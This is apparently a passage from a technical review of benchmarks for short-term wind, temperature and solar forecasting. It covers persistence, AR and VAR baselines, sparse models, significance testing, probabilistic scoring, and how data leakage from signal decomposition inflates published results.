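Adding wind measurements from the other two towers lowered the RMSE by 7% to 14%. Averaged over the seven months, the AR model, which used only Vansycle's own past, was 7% better than persistence, and the VAR was another 11% better than the AR model.

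Changing the weights with wind direction improved the forecasts by a further 1% to 3%. In westerly winds this model uses the last two readings at Vansycle and Kennewick and the last one at Goodnoe Hills. In easterly winds it drops Goodnoe Hills, which is then downwind. The correlation between the present wind at Goodnoe Hills and the wind at Vansycle two hours later is 0.61 in westerly winds and 0.30 in easterly.

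Stateline is a favorable site, however, because the Columbia Gorge channels the wind along one line and one tower is upwind most of the time. Gneiting and colleagues cite a Swiss study that found no benefit from off-site wind readings, because the upwind direction there changes with the weather.

### Weights that depend on the weather pattern

Browell, Drew and Philippopoulos (2018), in *Improved Very-short-term Spatio-temporal Wind Forecasting using Atmospheric Classification*, extended changing weights to 23 weather stations across the United Kingdom. They forecast hourly wind speed one to six hours ahead, using three lags and separate weights for each lead time. A separate constant for each hour of the day accounts for the daily cycle, so each equation has 23 × 3 + 24 = 93 coefficients.

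The weights also depend on the large-scale weather. An automatic classification sorted hourly maps of pressure and wind into 21 patterns, and a clustering method merged these into three groups: high pressure with moderate winds, calm conditions, and low pressure with strong winds. Each group has its own VAR. Browell and colleagues chose the settings on 2002–2005 by cross-validation, which repeatedly leaves out a tenth of the data for checking. These are the resulting RMSEs in metres per second:

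| Hours ahead | Persistence | VAR | VAR with daily cycle | Daily cycle and separate weights for 21 patterns | Daily cycle and separate weights for 3 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 2.35 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.88 | 1.82 |

In the test years 2006 and 2007, the version with three groups had an RMSE 7.8% lower than persistence at one hour and 23.9% lower at six hours. Its RMSE was 1.6% and 3.1% lower than that of the ordinary VAR with a daily cycle. It did better at all 23 stations, and the gain was largest in low-pressure weather.

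The 21-pattern version fails partly because it has too little data for each pattern. Splitting four years among 21 patterns leaves about 1,500 hours for each fit, and estimating 93 coefficients from so few hours adds about 6% to the squared error. Browell and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because accuracy already suffered with six or more groups. They suggest grouping the patterns by how much they help the forecast.

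The weather patterns in the test come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that is not available in real time, so a working system would have to use the latest analysis from a weather model. The paper also reports no single-series AR model, so, as with the 61 cities, the gain from adding the other stations is unknown.

### Sparse models

Most of the weights in a large VAR are useless. Wind in Seattle an hour ago does not affect wind in Miami now. A sparse VAR sets such weights to zero, and the usual tool is the lasso, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the sum of squared errors. Let $z_{j,t}$ be the $Kp$ predictors at time $t$ and $w_j$ their weights in the equation for series $i$. The lasso minimises

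$$\sum_t\Big(x_{i,t}-\sum_{j=1}^{Kp} w_j z_{j,t}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{Kp}|w_j|$$

If the predictors were uncorrelated and standardised, the lasso would move every least-squares weight towards zero by the same amount and stop at zero. With a shift of 0.05, a weight of 0.60 becomes 0.55 and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero. The forecaster chooses the penalty strength $\lambda$ using errors on held-out data from before the test period. All series need to be on the same scale before fitting, because otherwise the penalty's effect on a pressure variable would depend on whether it was measured in pascals or hectopascals.

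The plain lasso can keep a weight at lag 19 and drop those at lags 1 to 18. Nicholson and colleagues designed a penalty under which dropping one lag also drops all later ones. The number of lags kept can differ between equations, or even between pairs of series. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights instead, so it shrinks all of them but removes none.

The exact form of shrinkage may matter little. *Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models* (2025) compares several forms on simulated data. In one scenario with many series and the correct number of lags, the average forecast RMSE was 0.325 for the best form, 0.326 for the lasso and 0.327 for ridge.

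A map of the stations can replace the statistical selection. *Bayesian Generalized Network Autoregressive Model with Structured Shrinkage and Persistence Priors* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a model in which each station has a weight on its own past and all stations share one weight on the average of their neighbors. For 50 stations and one lag, this needs 51 weights instead of the 2,500 in a full VAR. The paper's version also shrinks the weights towards zero, more strongly for older readings and more distant neighbors. In the paper's simulations, it forecast better than a Bayesian VAR with all the weights. The usual Bayesian VAR pulls the weight on each series' own last value towards 1 and all others towards 0, so with little data its forecasts stay close to persistence.

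Power forecasters have developed several sparse VARs. *Solar power forecasting with sparse vector autoregression structures* (Cavalcante and Bessa, 2017) combines the lasso with a VAR for solar plants. *Correlation-Constrained and Sparsity-Controlled Vector Autoregressive Model for Spatio-Temporal Wind Power Forecasting* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2018) presents a sparse VAR for tens or hundreds of wind farms. *Online adaptive lasso estimation in vector autoregressive models* (Messner and Pinson) describes a method that updates the weights as new readings arrive. Some neural networks also aim to improve forecasts by sharing information between stations, but they don't assume that the forecast is a weighted sum of past readings.

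### Dimension reduction

Readings at nearby stations often rise and fall together, so a few spatial patterns can represent many series. The forecaster finds the patterns that account for most of the variance, expresses each hour's readings as a sum of those patterns with varying amplitudes, and fits a small VAR to the amplitudes. Kotharkar and Stein (2026) did this in *An Interpretable Low-Rank State-Space Model for Multi-Horizon Simulation* for daily temperature in five American regions, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 grid cells. Four patterns accounted for about 97% of the variance. A VAR on four amplitudes has 16 weights per lag, compared with nearly 17 million for a VAR on all 4,096 cells. They also used a ridge penalty to keep the small model stable.

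The discarded 3% is a problem at short lead times. If temperature at a cell has a standard deviation of 5 °C, discarding 3% of the variance introduces an error of 0.9 °C before forecasting begins, which is nearly as large as the 61-city model's one-hour RMSE. Kotharkar and Stein do not aim at local forecasts, and they forecast in steps of days. For a station forecast one hour ahead, the patterns are better used as extra predictors in the station's own AR model than as a replacement for it.

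### Recent evidence on the margin

Recent studies find gains of very different sizes. *Long memory network time series* (2025) modelled wind at Irish stations with and without terms for the other stations. Using a network that connects every station to every other reduced the prediction error by 0.5%, from 0.592 to 0.589. If the readings are daily averages, as in the classic Irish wind record, a small gain is expected because most weather systems cross the island in less than a day.

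Paulin and Elvira compared their method with ordinary and Bayesian VARs and with separate models of each series, on datasets that included weather and air quality. Their model adds a moving-average term, a weighted sum of recent forecast errors, which can replace many lags when sensors are noisy. It matched or beat all the alternatives. A VAR without this term may therefore understate how much other series can improve a forecast.

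*A conditional and regularized approach for large-scale spatiotemporal wind power forecasting* reports that recent readings from neighboring sites improve autoregressive forecasts, but that penalties such as the lasso have added little over benchmark models for wind power when the weights stay the same in all weather. It therefore fits the weights to conditions similar to the present ones. The Stateline and British results support that approach for wind, although at Stateline most of the gain came from adding the towers and only a little from changing the weights.

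## Scoring a new model against the benchmarks

A fair test scores all three benchmarks on the same hours as the new model and gives them the same information. One of the three, the single-station autoregressive model, is missing from the studies of 61 American cities and 23 British stations.

### Running the comparison

1. **Split the record by time.** The oldest part is for fitting, the next for choices such as the number of lags or the size of a neural network, and the latest for the test. A random split can put 14:00 in the test and 13:00 and 15:00 in the training data. With an hourly autocorrelation of 0.95, the model has then nearly seen the answer. The test should cover at least a year, and the seasonal averages must come from the training data alone.

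2. **Issue forecasts from many start times.** Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, describe this as rolling-origin evaluation: the start moves forward through the test period, and the forecaster may refit the models as new readings arrive. Starting every hour also keeps lead time separate from time of day. If every forecast starts at midnight, the three-hour score describes only 03:00. Persistence has to move with the start too. On a monthly series in their paper, its RMSE was 37.1 with one fixed start and 31.2 with a moving one.

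3. **Give every method the same readings at the same moment.** ECMWF's midnight run reaches users from 05:40. At 08:00, a forecaster who wants the temperature at 09:00 can use only the ninth hour of that run. An archive also holds the 06:00 run, but with a similar delay it would not arrive until about 11:40. A researcher who uses it for the 08:00 forecast gives the weather model an advantage that no user would have had.

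4. **Score each lead time separately.** If a missing input stops the new model at some hours, those hours have to come out of the scores of every method.

5. **Report persistence, AR and VAR side by side.** The VAR should use the same stations and variables as the new model.

The next table adds an invented new model to the earlier example of a downwind and an upwind station. The errors are RMSEs in °C:

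| Hours ahead | Persistence | AR(1) | VAR(1) | New model | Skill against persistence | Skill against AR | Skill against VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 2.05 | 1.66 | 1.60 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 2.54 | 2.19 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

The new model beats persistence at every lead time. But most of its gain comes from the upwind thermometer, and a model with two weights gains nearly as much from the same thermometer.

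The table should include the errors themselves because skill scores are biased in small samples. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* derives this bias for two equally accurate forecasts with independent, normally distributed errors. Their skill score for mean square error should average zero, but over $N$ cases it averages $-2/(N-2)$, which is −0.25 for ten cases and −0.02 for a hundred. The difference between the two mean square errors does not have this bias.

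### The Diebold-Mariano test

A model that beats the AR benchmark by 2% over a test period may have been lucky. The usual check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each hour $t$, take the difference between the squared errors of the two forecasts:

$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2$$

If the forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, the expected value of $d_t$ is zero. The test divides the average difference $\bar d$ over $n$ forecasts by its standard error:

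$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n}\left(\gamma_0 + 2\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k\right)}}$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the autocovariance of $d_t$ at lag $k$, and $h$ is the lead time in steps. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Without the sum, this would be an ordinary $t$-statistic, which assumes independent cases. Forecasts issued hourly are not independent, because a front that arrives unexpectedly at 15:00 causes errors in both the six-hour forecast issued at noon and the one issued at 13:00. A thousand hourly forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

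Suppose a new model's four-hour forecasts, started hourly 1,000 times, have a mean square error 0.10 °C² below that of the AR model. The difference in squared error between the two models, $d_t$, has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C². Treating the cases as independent gives a standard error of 0.047 and a statistic of 2.1, which looks significant. But if the autocorrelations of $d_t$ at lags one to three are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the variance of the average is 3.4 times as large and the statistic falls to 1.1. The forecaster would then need about 2,900 hours of forecasts, or four months, for the same difference to be significant.

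The test works with absolute errors as well as squared errors. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust $t$-statistic that works for a wide class of error measures.

Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that when the test period is short, the estimated variance is frequently negative for forecasts several steps ahead. At two steps the estimate is proportional to $\gamma_0+2\gamma_1$, which is negative if the estimated lag-1 autocorrelation is below −0.5. Giving later lags smaller weights, which fall linearly to zero, keeps the estimate from going negative.

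The test also needs more lags than the formula includes, because large weather forecast errors come in spells that last for days. A day or two of lags with these falling weights is safer. With several stations, the forecaster should average $d_t$ over the stations and test that single series. Otherwise fifty stations under the same front count as fifty independent cases.

*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* says that the Diebold-Mariano test was meant to compare forecasts, not models, and that simpler full-sample methods are better for choosing between models. Many users assume the test has a broader purpose. A significant result favours one set of forecasts, made with particular weights and readings. It doesn't show whether an AR model with other lags would have done as well.

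### Scores that mislead

*A vector autoregressive methodology for short-term weather forecasting* applies a VAR to weather in Lebanon. Its abstract reports about 96.67% "precision", averaged over minimum temperature, maximum humidity and precipitation, but no score for persistence. If precision means 100% minus the average percentage error, the score depends on the unit. A miss of 1 °C at 20 °C gives 95%, but the same miss gives 97.4% in Fahrenheit and 99.7% in kelvin. Where the maximum humidity is usually near 85%, copying yesterday's value and missing by 4 points also gives 95%. For rain, the percentage error is undefined on a dry day because the calculation divides by zero. So a forecast scoring 96.67% could be excellent or worse than copying yesterday's value.

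The share of variance that a forecast explains, $R^2$, has the same weakness. Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, report an $R^2$ of 0.9976 for a neural network forecasting simulated temperature 15 minutes ahead, compared with 0.9971 for persistence.

Pooling cases from different climates can make forecasts with no skill appear skilful. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two islands where forecasting is impossible, so the forecasts are random draws from each island's own climate. The average temperature is +1 on one island and −1 on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, and the forecast event is a temperature above zero. This happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. The equitable threat score is correctly zero when calculated for each island separately.

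In the pooled data, the event happens on half of all days, so random guessing at that rate would produce hits on 25% of days. The forecasts produce hits on 36.7% of days, because most forecasts for the warm island are "warm". The pooled score is (0.367 − 0.25)/(0.633 − 0.25) = 0.30, where 0.633 is the share of days with a hit, a miss or a false alarm.

The effect is also large for real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over the contiguous United States, using data from January and February of 25 years. The pooled score was 0.415, but it was about 0.28 when they separately scored six groups of places with similar rain frequency and averaged the results.

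Hamill and Juras point out that pooling forecasts across seasons and times of day should inflate skill scores, as pooling across stations does. Suppose January averages 2 °C and July 22 °C, and anomalies in both months have a standard deviation of 3 °C. Forecasting each month's average gives a mean square error of 9 °C², while a reference forecast of the overall average, 12 °C, gives 109 °C². The skill score is then 0.92, even though the forecast contains nothing beyond the monthly averages. Scoring seasons and stations separately avoids this, as does using a climatology for each hour and season as the reference. Hamill and Juras also advise running climatological forecasts through the scoring method first, to check that their skill score is zero.

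Averaging over lead times hides the hours in which persistence is strongest. For example, suppose temperature anomalies have a standard deviation of 3 °C and an hourly autoregressive weight of 0.9, and a new model has an RMSE of 2.3 °C at every lead time up to 72 hours. Over all 72 hours, persistence has an RMSE of 3.97 °C, so the new model's skill score is 0.42. But persistence beats the new model in each of the first three hours, with RMSEs of 1.34, 1.85 and 2.21 °C. Those hours contribute less than 1% of persistence's total squared error, so they barely affect the average.

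The choice of reference can matter as much as the model, as the solar scores of Liu and colleagues showed. A benchmark can also be weak because nobody tuned it. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of Informer, a neural network for long forecasts whose paper won an award at a leading AI conference in 2021. The paper compared Informer on hourly electricity data with an autoregressive model that ignored the daily and yearly cycles. Informer had lower errors until Hewamalage and colleagues added sine and cosine terms for those cycles to the benchmark. On the electrical transformer temperature data, 720 hours ahead, the mean square errors on the paper's scale were 0.659 for the original benchmark, 0.269 for Informer and 0.140 for the benchmark with cycles.

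The AR benchmark should get the same care as the new model, including cycle removal, a search over lags and the latest readings at every forecast start. It should also be fitted to minimise the same error measure. If the new model minimises absolute errors, the AR model minimises squared errors and the table reports MAE, the new model has an advantage unrelated to its design.

### When the future enters the inputs

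Many wind forecasters split the series into fast and slow components, forecast each one and add the results. This is valid if they split only the readings available when the forecast starts. According to *Wind Speed Forecasting Based on Data Decomposition and Deep Learning Models* (2024), most such studies instead split the whole series before dividing it into training and test data.

A three-hour moving average shows why this is fatal. Let the slow component be

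$$s_t = \frac{x_{t-1}+x_t+x_{t+1}}{3}$$

If the last two readings are 5 and 6 metres per second and the centred three-reading average $s_t$ is 6, the next reading must be 3 × 6 − 6 − 5 = 7. The forecast is perfect because $s_t$ already includes the next reading. Empirical mode decomposition (EMD), a common method for wind, has the same flaw, though it is harder to see. EMD draws one smooth curve through the peaks of the series and another through the troughs, then subtracts the mean of the two curves from the series. After the latest peak, the upper curve depends on the height of the next peak, which has not yet occurred.

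Jiang and colleagues trained the same neural network on hourly winds from a buoy off the American East Coast with and without this leak. It forecast one hour ahead from the last twelve readings. Without any decomposition, its RMSE was 1.24 metres per second, against 1.29 for persistence. These are its errors with three kinds of decomposition:

| Decomposition | Whole series decomposed first (m/s) | Past readings only (m/s) |
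|---|---|---|
| EMD | 0.57 | 1.41 |
| Wavelet transform | 0.36 | 1.34 |
| Singular spectrum analysis | 0.06 | 1.35 |

When the decompositions used only past readings, every one of them made the network worse than persistence. The leak also appears on a random walk, for which persistence is the best forecast in theory. Hewamalage and colleagues found that a model using EMD of the whole series beat persistence on a random walk, while the same model with EMD redone at each forecast start was significantly worse.

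The result in Wang (2021), *A combined model for short-term wind speed forecasting*, looks very much like the leaked column. Wang used hourly winds at two stations in Michigan, with 50 days for training and 11 for testing. At the first station, the one-hour RMSE was 1.19 metres per second for persistence and between 1.17 and 1.27 for four standard methods. Wang's method, which forecasts EMD components separately and adds the forecasts, had an RMSE of 0.59. Wang reports a 103% improvement over persistence, calculated by dividing by the new model's error. The ordinary skill score, which divides by the error of persistence, is 0.51.

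Wang's description makes the decomposition of the wind series the first step. It does not limit this step to the training days or repeat it at each start time. The results also point to a leak:

- Four other learning methods had errors of 0.63 or 0.64 once they used the EMD components, so the gain comes from the decomposition and hardly depends on the method.
- The three-hour forecast, at 0.85, was better than persistence one hour ahead.
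- At the second station, the slowest components had one-hour errors of 0.000 to three decimals. In real use, the slow components at the latest reading are uncertain, because they change when new readings arrive.

The evidence is indirect but strong enough to justify setting aside the 0.59 until someone repeats the test with EMD redone at every forecast start. *VMDNet* (2025) shows the safe way to use decomposition in forecasting electricity demand, with the model decomposing each input window separately.

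Decomposing the training and test periods separately removes only part of the leak. *Multi-Horizon Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting for Mountainous Wind Farms* measured the effect at one Chinese wind farm. The one-hour error was 5.26% with the two periods decomposed separately and 2.72% with the whole 91-day record decomposed at once. The separate version still decomposes the 33 test days together, so an input on day 3 can depend on data from day 4. Cutting the test period into single days raised the average error by 0.95 percentage points, partly because short windows cannot resolve slow variations. The paper therefore describes its results as an offline best case.

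Decomposition can inflate a model's score even without leakage, if the score is computed on the separate components. Bendeş (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Metaheuristic Optimization of a DWT–BiLSTM Architecture for Wind Speed Forecasting*, combined a wavelet transform with a neural network at eight Turkish stations and tuned it with eight search algorithms, which trained 480,000 trial models. The one-hour skill against persistence was +0.44 when measured on the separate, normalised components. After Bendeş added the components back together, the RMSE was 1.01 to 1.06 metres per second, compared with 0.65 for persistence, so the skill was about −0.6. The model recommended by the search did worse than persistence at all eight stations.

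This type of wavelet transform halves the number of values at each level, so neighbouring values at level four are 16 hours apart. Persistence of the components is therefore probably a much weaker reference than persistence of the hourly wind. Bendeş also trained on two years, used the third to decide when to stop training and tested on the fourth. The result was again 1.01 against 0.65.

Leakage made little difference: the skill was −0.54 when Bendeş decomposed the whole series and −0.59 when the training data were kept separate. The test period was still decomposed in one piece, but any remaining leak would only have helped a model that already scored worse than the benchmark. Wang's model and Bendeş's both forecast components, so showing whether either beats persistence would require a score in metres per second, with the decomposition redone at each start time.

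### Probability forecasts from the benchmarks

A new model may forecast a probability distribution instead of a single number, and the benchmarks can do the same. If an AR model's random errors are normal, its forecast distribution is normal too, with the usual forecast as its mean and the error variance at that lead time as its variance. At the AR(2) station used earlier, the RMSE is 1.29 °C at one hour and 2.71 °C at six. The 90% range extends 1.645 times the RMSE on each side of the forecast, which gives ±2.1 °C and ±4.5 °C. A VAR gives a normal distribution for each series in the same way.

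Persistence can give a probabilistic forecast without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a three-hour forecast at 14:00, the forecaster takes the errors that persistence made from 14:00 on each of the last 20 days and adds each one to the present reading, which gives an ensemble of 20 values. Using the same hour matters because the past errors then include the usual change between 14:00 and 17:00.

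The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures such forecasts. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and $y$ is the observation, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \langle|X-y|\rangle - \tfrac12\langle|X-X'|\rangle$$

The first term penalises outcomes far from the observation. The second gives credit for spread, so that an honest range scores better than a falsely narrow one. Lower is better, and the score has the units of the variable. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it becomes

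$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\left(2\Phi(z)-1\right)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right], \qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Suppose an AR model forecasts 10.0 °C with a standard deviation of 1.3 °C, and the thermometer then shows 11.3 °C. With $z=1$, the bracket is 0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564 = 0.602, and the CRPS is 0.78 °C. A small persistence ensemble of 8.5, 9.5, 10.0, 10.5 and 11.5 °C has an average distance of 1.38 °C from the observation and 1.12 °C between draws. Its CRPS is 1.38 − 0.56 = 0.82 °C.

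For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, which here would be 1.3 °C. Comparing a new probability forecast's CRPS with the MAE of persistence is still unfair, because stating the right spread lowers the score without any better forecast of the temperature. If the errors are normal with the stated spread, the CRPS averages $0.564\sigma$, which is 29% below the $0.798\sigma$ MAE of the same forecast's centre. The Chinese wind-power model shows a similar gap, with a CRPS 24% below its MAE at 15 minutes, 28% at one hour and 30% at four hours. A new probability forecast should therefore be compared with the persistence ensemble and the AR distribution, using the CRPS for all of them at each lead time.

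## How hard the benchmarks are to beat at weather stations

Few papers compare a new model with persistence, the mixture and an autoregressive model on the same hours, but several recent ones include at least one simple forecast. Together with the error formulas for persistence and the mixture, their results roughly show how much an elaborate model gains for wind, temperature and sunshine.

### Wind at Swiss stations

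In *PeakWeather*, Zambon, Cattaneo and colleagues (2025) published more than eight years of ten-minute readings from 302 Swiss stations. For their main test, they converted the wind at 160 of these stations to hourly values and forecast its eastward and northward components for each of the next 24 hours. They tuned the models on October 2023 to September 2024 and tested them on the following year.

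The test has two forms of persistence, one repeating the last hourly value and the other the value from the same hour yesterday. The neural networks read the past 24 hours, and some of them also pass information between stations. Chronos-2 is a network with 120 million weights, already trained on many other time series. It read the last 60 days at one station and had no training on Swiss data. ICON is the physical model that MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, runs every three hours on a grid of about 1 km. These are the MAEs, averaged over the 24 hours:

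| Forecast | Components (m/s) | Speed (m/s) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, same hour yesterday | 1.59 | 1.52 | 58° |
| Persistence, last value | 1.52 | 1.47 | 60° |
| ICON | 1.13 | 1.11 | 39° |
| Chronos-2 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 43° |
| Network, own station only | 1.08 | 1.03 | 41° |
| Best network, all stations | 0.99 | 0.96 | 37° |

On the components, the best network's error is 35% lower than persistence's and 12% lower than ICON's. Much of its advantage over the single-station network comes from neighbouring stations. When Zambon and colleagues added them to the same type of network, the error fell by 7%, which is at the low end of the gains from the extra towers at Stateline.

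Chronos-2 is the only method with a larger error for wind speed than for the two wind components. It calculates speed from its component forecasts, which understates the speed whenever the direction is uncertain.

The trained networks beat persistence at every lead time, and the better ones beat ICON up to about 12 hours ahead. After that ICON is more accurate, especially for wind direction. ICON's error hardly changes with lead time. Zambon and colleagues suspect the cause is the mismatch between a grid cell and the station's exact location.

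Persistence should therefore beat ICON at the very start. Persistence's error averages 1.52 m/s over all 24 hours, only 4% less than its 1.59 m/s at 24 hours, so it must level off quickly. An AR(1) series with this property has an hourly weight of about 0.65, and its persistence error would pass ICON's 1.13 m/s between the first and second hour. This rough calculation ignores the daily wind cycle, which might extend persistence's advantage to three hours.

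Zambon and colleagues also score probabilistic forecasts with the energy score, which extends the CRPS to both wind components at once. The best network beats ICON by 21% on this score, but the networks were trained to minimise it. Probabilistic persistence is at a disadvantage because its spread, the standard deviation of the last 24 hourly values, is the same at every lead time and much too wide one hour ahead. The persistence ensemble described earlier would be a fairer reference.

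### What the mixture would have scored

The Swiss test includes no climatology, mixture or autoregressive benchmark. Voyant and colleagues ran such benchmarks on hourly wind at Nancy, in eastern France, and their results suggest how much the omission matters.

Besides persistence and the mixture, they tried exponential smoothing, a weighted average of all past readings that gives older ones less weight. They also proposed a forecast called ARTU, which uses the present reading and the one $h$ hours ago to forecast $h$ hours ahead. It takes its weights from the autocorrelations at $h$ and $2h$ and allows for instrument noise. With autocorrelations of 0.4 and 0.3 and 1% noise, the weights are 0.33 and 0.16. The two-lag Yule-Walker equations give 0.33 and 0.17, so ARTU is nearly an ordinary AR(2) model with lags of $h$ and $2h$. The last method averages persistence, the mixture, exponential smoothing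 and ARTU.

These are the RMSEs for wind speed with the cycle removed, as a percentage of the mean speed. The original rows are labelled 15, 75 and 150 minutes, but the series is hourly and the text gives the last row as ten hours, so the lead times must be one, five and ten hours.

| Forecast | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 39.9 | 55.2 | 58.5 |
| Mixture | 35.1 | 41.3 | 42.1 |
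| Exponential smoothing | 36.3 | 42.2 | 42.9 |
| ARTU | 35.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| Average of the four | 34.9 | 42.1 | 43.3 |

The mixture's squared error should be $(1+r)/2$ times that of persistence. Solving for $r$ gives autocorrelations of 0.55, 0.12 and 0.03. Climatology would then have an error of about 42% at every lead time, so persistence is slightly better than it one hour ahead and far worse five hours ahead. More complicated methods improve little on the mixture at Nancy.

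At ten hours, the MAE of persistence is 1.42 times that of the mixture. If that ratio also holds for Swiss winds a day ahead, forecasting the average wind for the hour and season would have an MAE of about 1.1 m/s, as good as ICON. If yesterday's wind still has a correlation of 0.2 with today's, the MAE would be nearer 1.3 m/s. The best network beats persistence by 35%, but it would beat this forecast by only 11% to 21%. That is still a real gain, but about half of the apparent skill in the table would come from comparing against persistence, which is a poor reference for most of the day.

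### Temperature

Zambon and colleagues ran a second test on temperature, again averaged over 24 hours. At the stations used in training, the MAE was 3.16 °C for the last value, 2.34 °C for yesterday's value, 1.63 °C for Chronos-2, 1.49 °C for the best network and 1.48 °C for ICON. Of the two forms of persistence, yesterday's value is much more accurate because it includes the daily cycle.

ICON and the network tied overall, but their results differed by type of station. At full weather stations ICON had the smaller error, 1.42 °C against 1.48 °C. At rain gauges its error was much larger, 1.95 °C against 1.52 °C. The thermometers at rain gauges can be of lower quality because they are there to tell rain from snow, and a network can learn such a sensor's typical errors while a physical model can't.

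The temperature test also held back 40 stations from training. At these stations, the best network had an MAE of 1.63 °C, compared with 1.45 °C for ICON. Zambon and colleagues write that the two networks that share information between stations still do significantly better than ICON there. But both had higher MAEs than ICON, and only one had a better energy score, by 2%.

Anomaly persistence and the mixture are again missing from the comparison. At Hamburg, the mixture's RMSE averaged over 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours was about 15% below that of anomaly persistence a day ahead. The same reduction would lower the Swiss figure of 2.34 °C to about 2.0 °C. The best network would then be 25% better than the mixture, compared with 36% better than yesterday's value, so a good model can still improve substantially on the benchmarks for temperature a day ahead.

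Persistence leaves much less room for improvement one hour ahead than at longer lead times. In Voyant and colleagues' temperature data from Nancy, with the cycle removed, the mixture's RMSE was 3% below that of persistence at one hour, 17% below at five hours and 28% below at ten. Removing the cycle mattered more than the choice of method, since it cut the error of persistence at five hours from 27.9% to 14.7% of the mean temperature.

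They add that few machine-learning methods are likely to improve significantly on these results, but the Hamburg regression beat the mixture by 19% at six hours. The 28% gap at Nancy also looks too large compared with the mixture's 7% gain at Hamburg at twelve hours. Part of the difference may be because Voyant and colleagues divide by the trend instead of subtracting it, which exaggerates winter anomalies when temperatures are in Celsius.

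### Solar radiation

For sunshine, Voyant and colleagues applied the same methods to the clear-sky index, with at least two years of data per site. These are their RMSEs at Ajaccio, in Corsica, as a percentage of the mean radiation:

| Forecast | 1 hour | 3 hours | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-sky persistence | 22.1 | 40.2 | 55.0 |
| Mixture | 21.3 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| ARTU | 21.3 | 30.3 | 33.9 |
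| Average of the four | 20.5 | 30.8 | 36.5 |

A neural network on the same data had an error of slightly under 20% at one hour, about 10% better than persistence but only 2% or 3% better than the average of four forecasts that need no training. Persistence had the lowest mean absolute error of the simple methods at one hour, 11.9% against 13.9% for the average. Alonso-Suárez and colleagues also found persistence best by this measure in South America.

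The mixture's advantage over persistence varies by location. Over lead times of one to ten hours, its absolute error was 27% lower than that of persistence at Le Raizet in Guadeloupe, 21% lower at Bastia, about 15% lower at Ajaccio and Melbourne, and 1% lower at Nancy, where exponential smoothing was best. Voyant and colleagues suspect that their clear-sky model works less well at Nancy.

A test on the Greek island of Tilos used 15-minute readings from a tilted sensor. One step ahead, persistence had an RMSE of 13.5% and the mixture 19.3%, although in theory the mixture's squared error cannot be larger if the series is stationary and the correlation is right. The RMSE of persistence then rose to 59% at 75 minutes and 117% at 150 minutes, while the mixture's stayed at 25% to 26%. Errors as large as those of persistence suggest extreme values of the clear-sky index when the sun is low. Such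 values would also lower the estimated correlation, and hence the mixture's weight on persistence. At 15 minutes, a forecaster should therefore include plain clear-sky persistence as a benchmark alongside the mixture.

Voyant and colleagues recommend trying all the simple methods and keeping the best, and they consider the average of the four the safest single choice. In 2022 the default in solar papers was still clear-sky persistence, and the mixture was a recent alternative. The 2026 work on solar plants described earlier still carries a clear-sky ratio forward. Voyant and colleagues repeat a common rule of thumb in the field that a 1% better forecast brings about 2% more economic gain.

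### Networks that lose to persistence

Hebishy, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Low-cost IoT real-time environmental monitoring and one-hour LSTM forecasting*, put a set of sensors costing about 21 dollars in a garden in the Nile Delta for 21 days. For each of seven sensors, they trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one time step to the next, to forecast the next 60 minutes from the last 120. They trained on the first 70% of the record and tested on the last 15%.

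They fitted three of the seven networks to the change from one minute to the next, because a statistical test suggested that those series wander. The other four networks forecast the reading itself. The table shows the MAEs over the hour, in °C, percentage points of humidity and raw sensor units:

| Sensor | Network fitted to | LSTM | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | readings | 2.72 | 1.47 |
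| Humidity | readings | 4.37 | 3.13 |
| Rain | readings | 61.8 | 5.3 |
| Carbon monoxide | readings | 17.1 | 3.9 |
| Soil moisture | changes | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| Methane | changes | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Air quality | changes | 1.71 | 1.75 |

Every network fitted to readings did worse than the benchmark, most of them by a wide margin, while two of the three fitted to changes beat it by 2%. A network that forecasts changes starts from the last reading, so if it has learned nothing it forecasts no change and matches persistence, whereas a network that forecasts the reading must first learn to reproduce the present level.

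The garden warmed by about 0.3 °C a day, and the middle of the test period came twelve days after the middle of the training period, so the trend made the test period about 3.6 °C warmer. Hebishy and colleagues blame this shift for the difficulty, and they are surely right. Several years of data, or a model of anomalies, would have avoided the problem.

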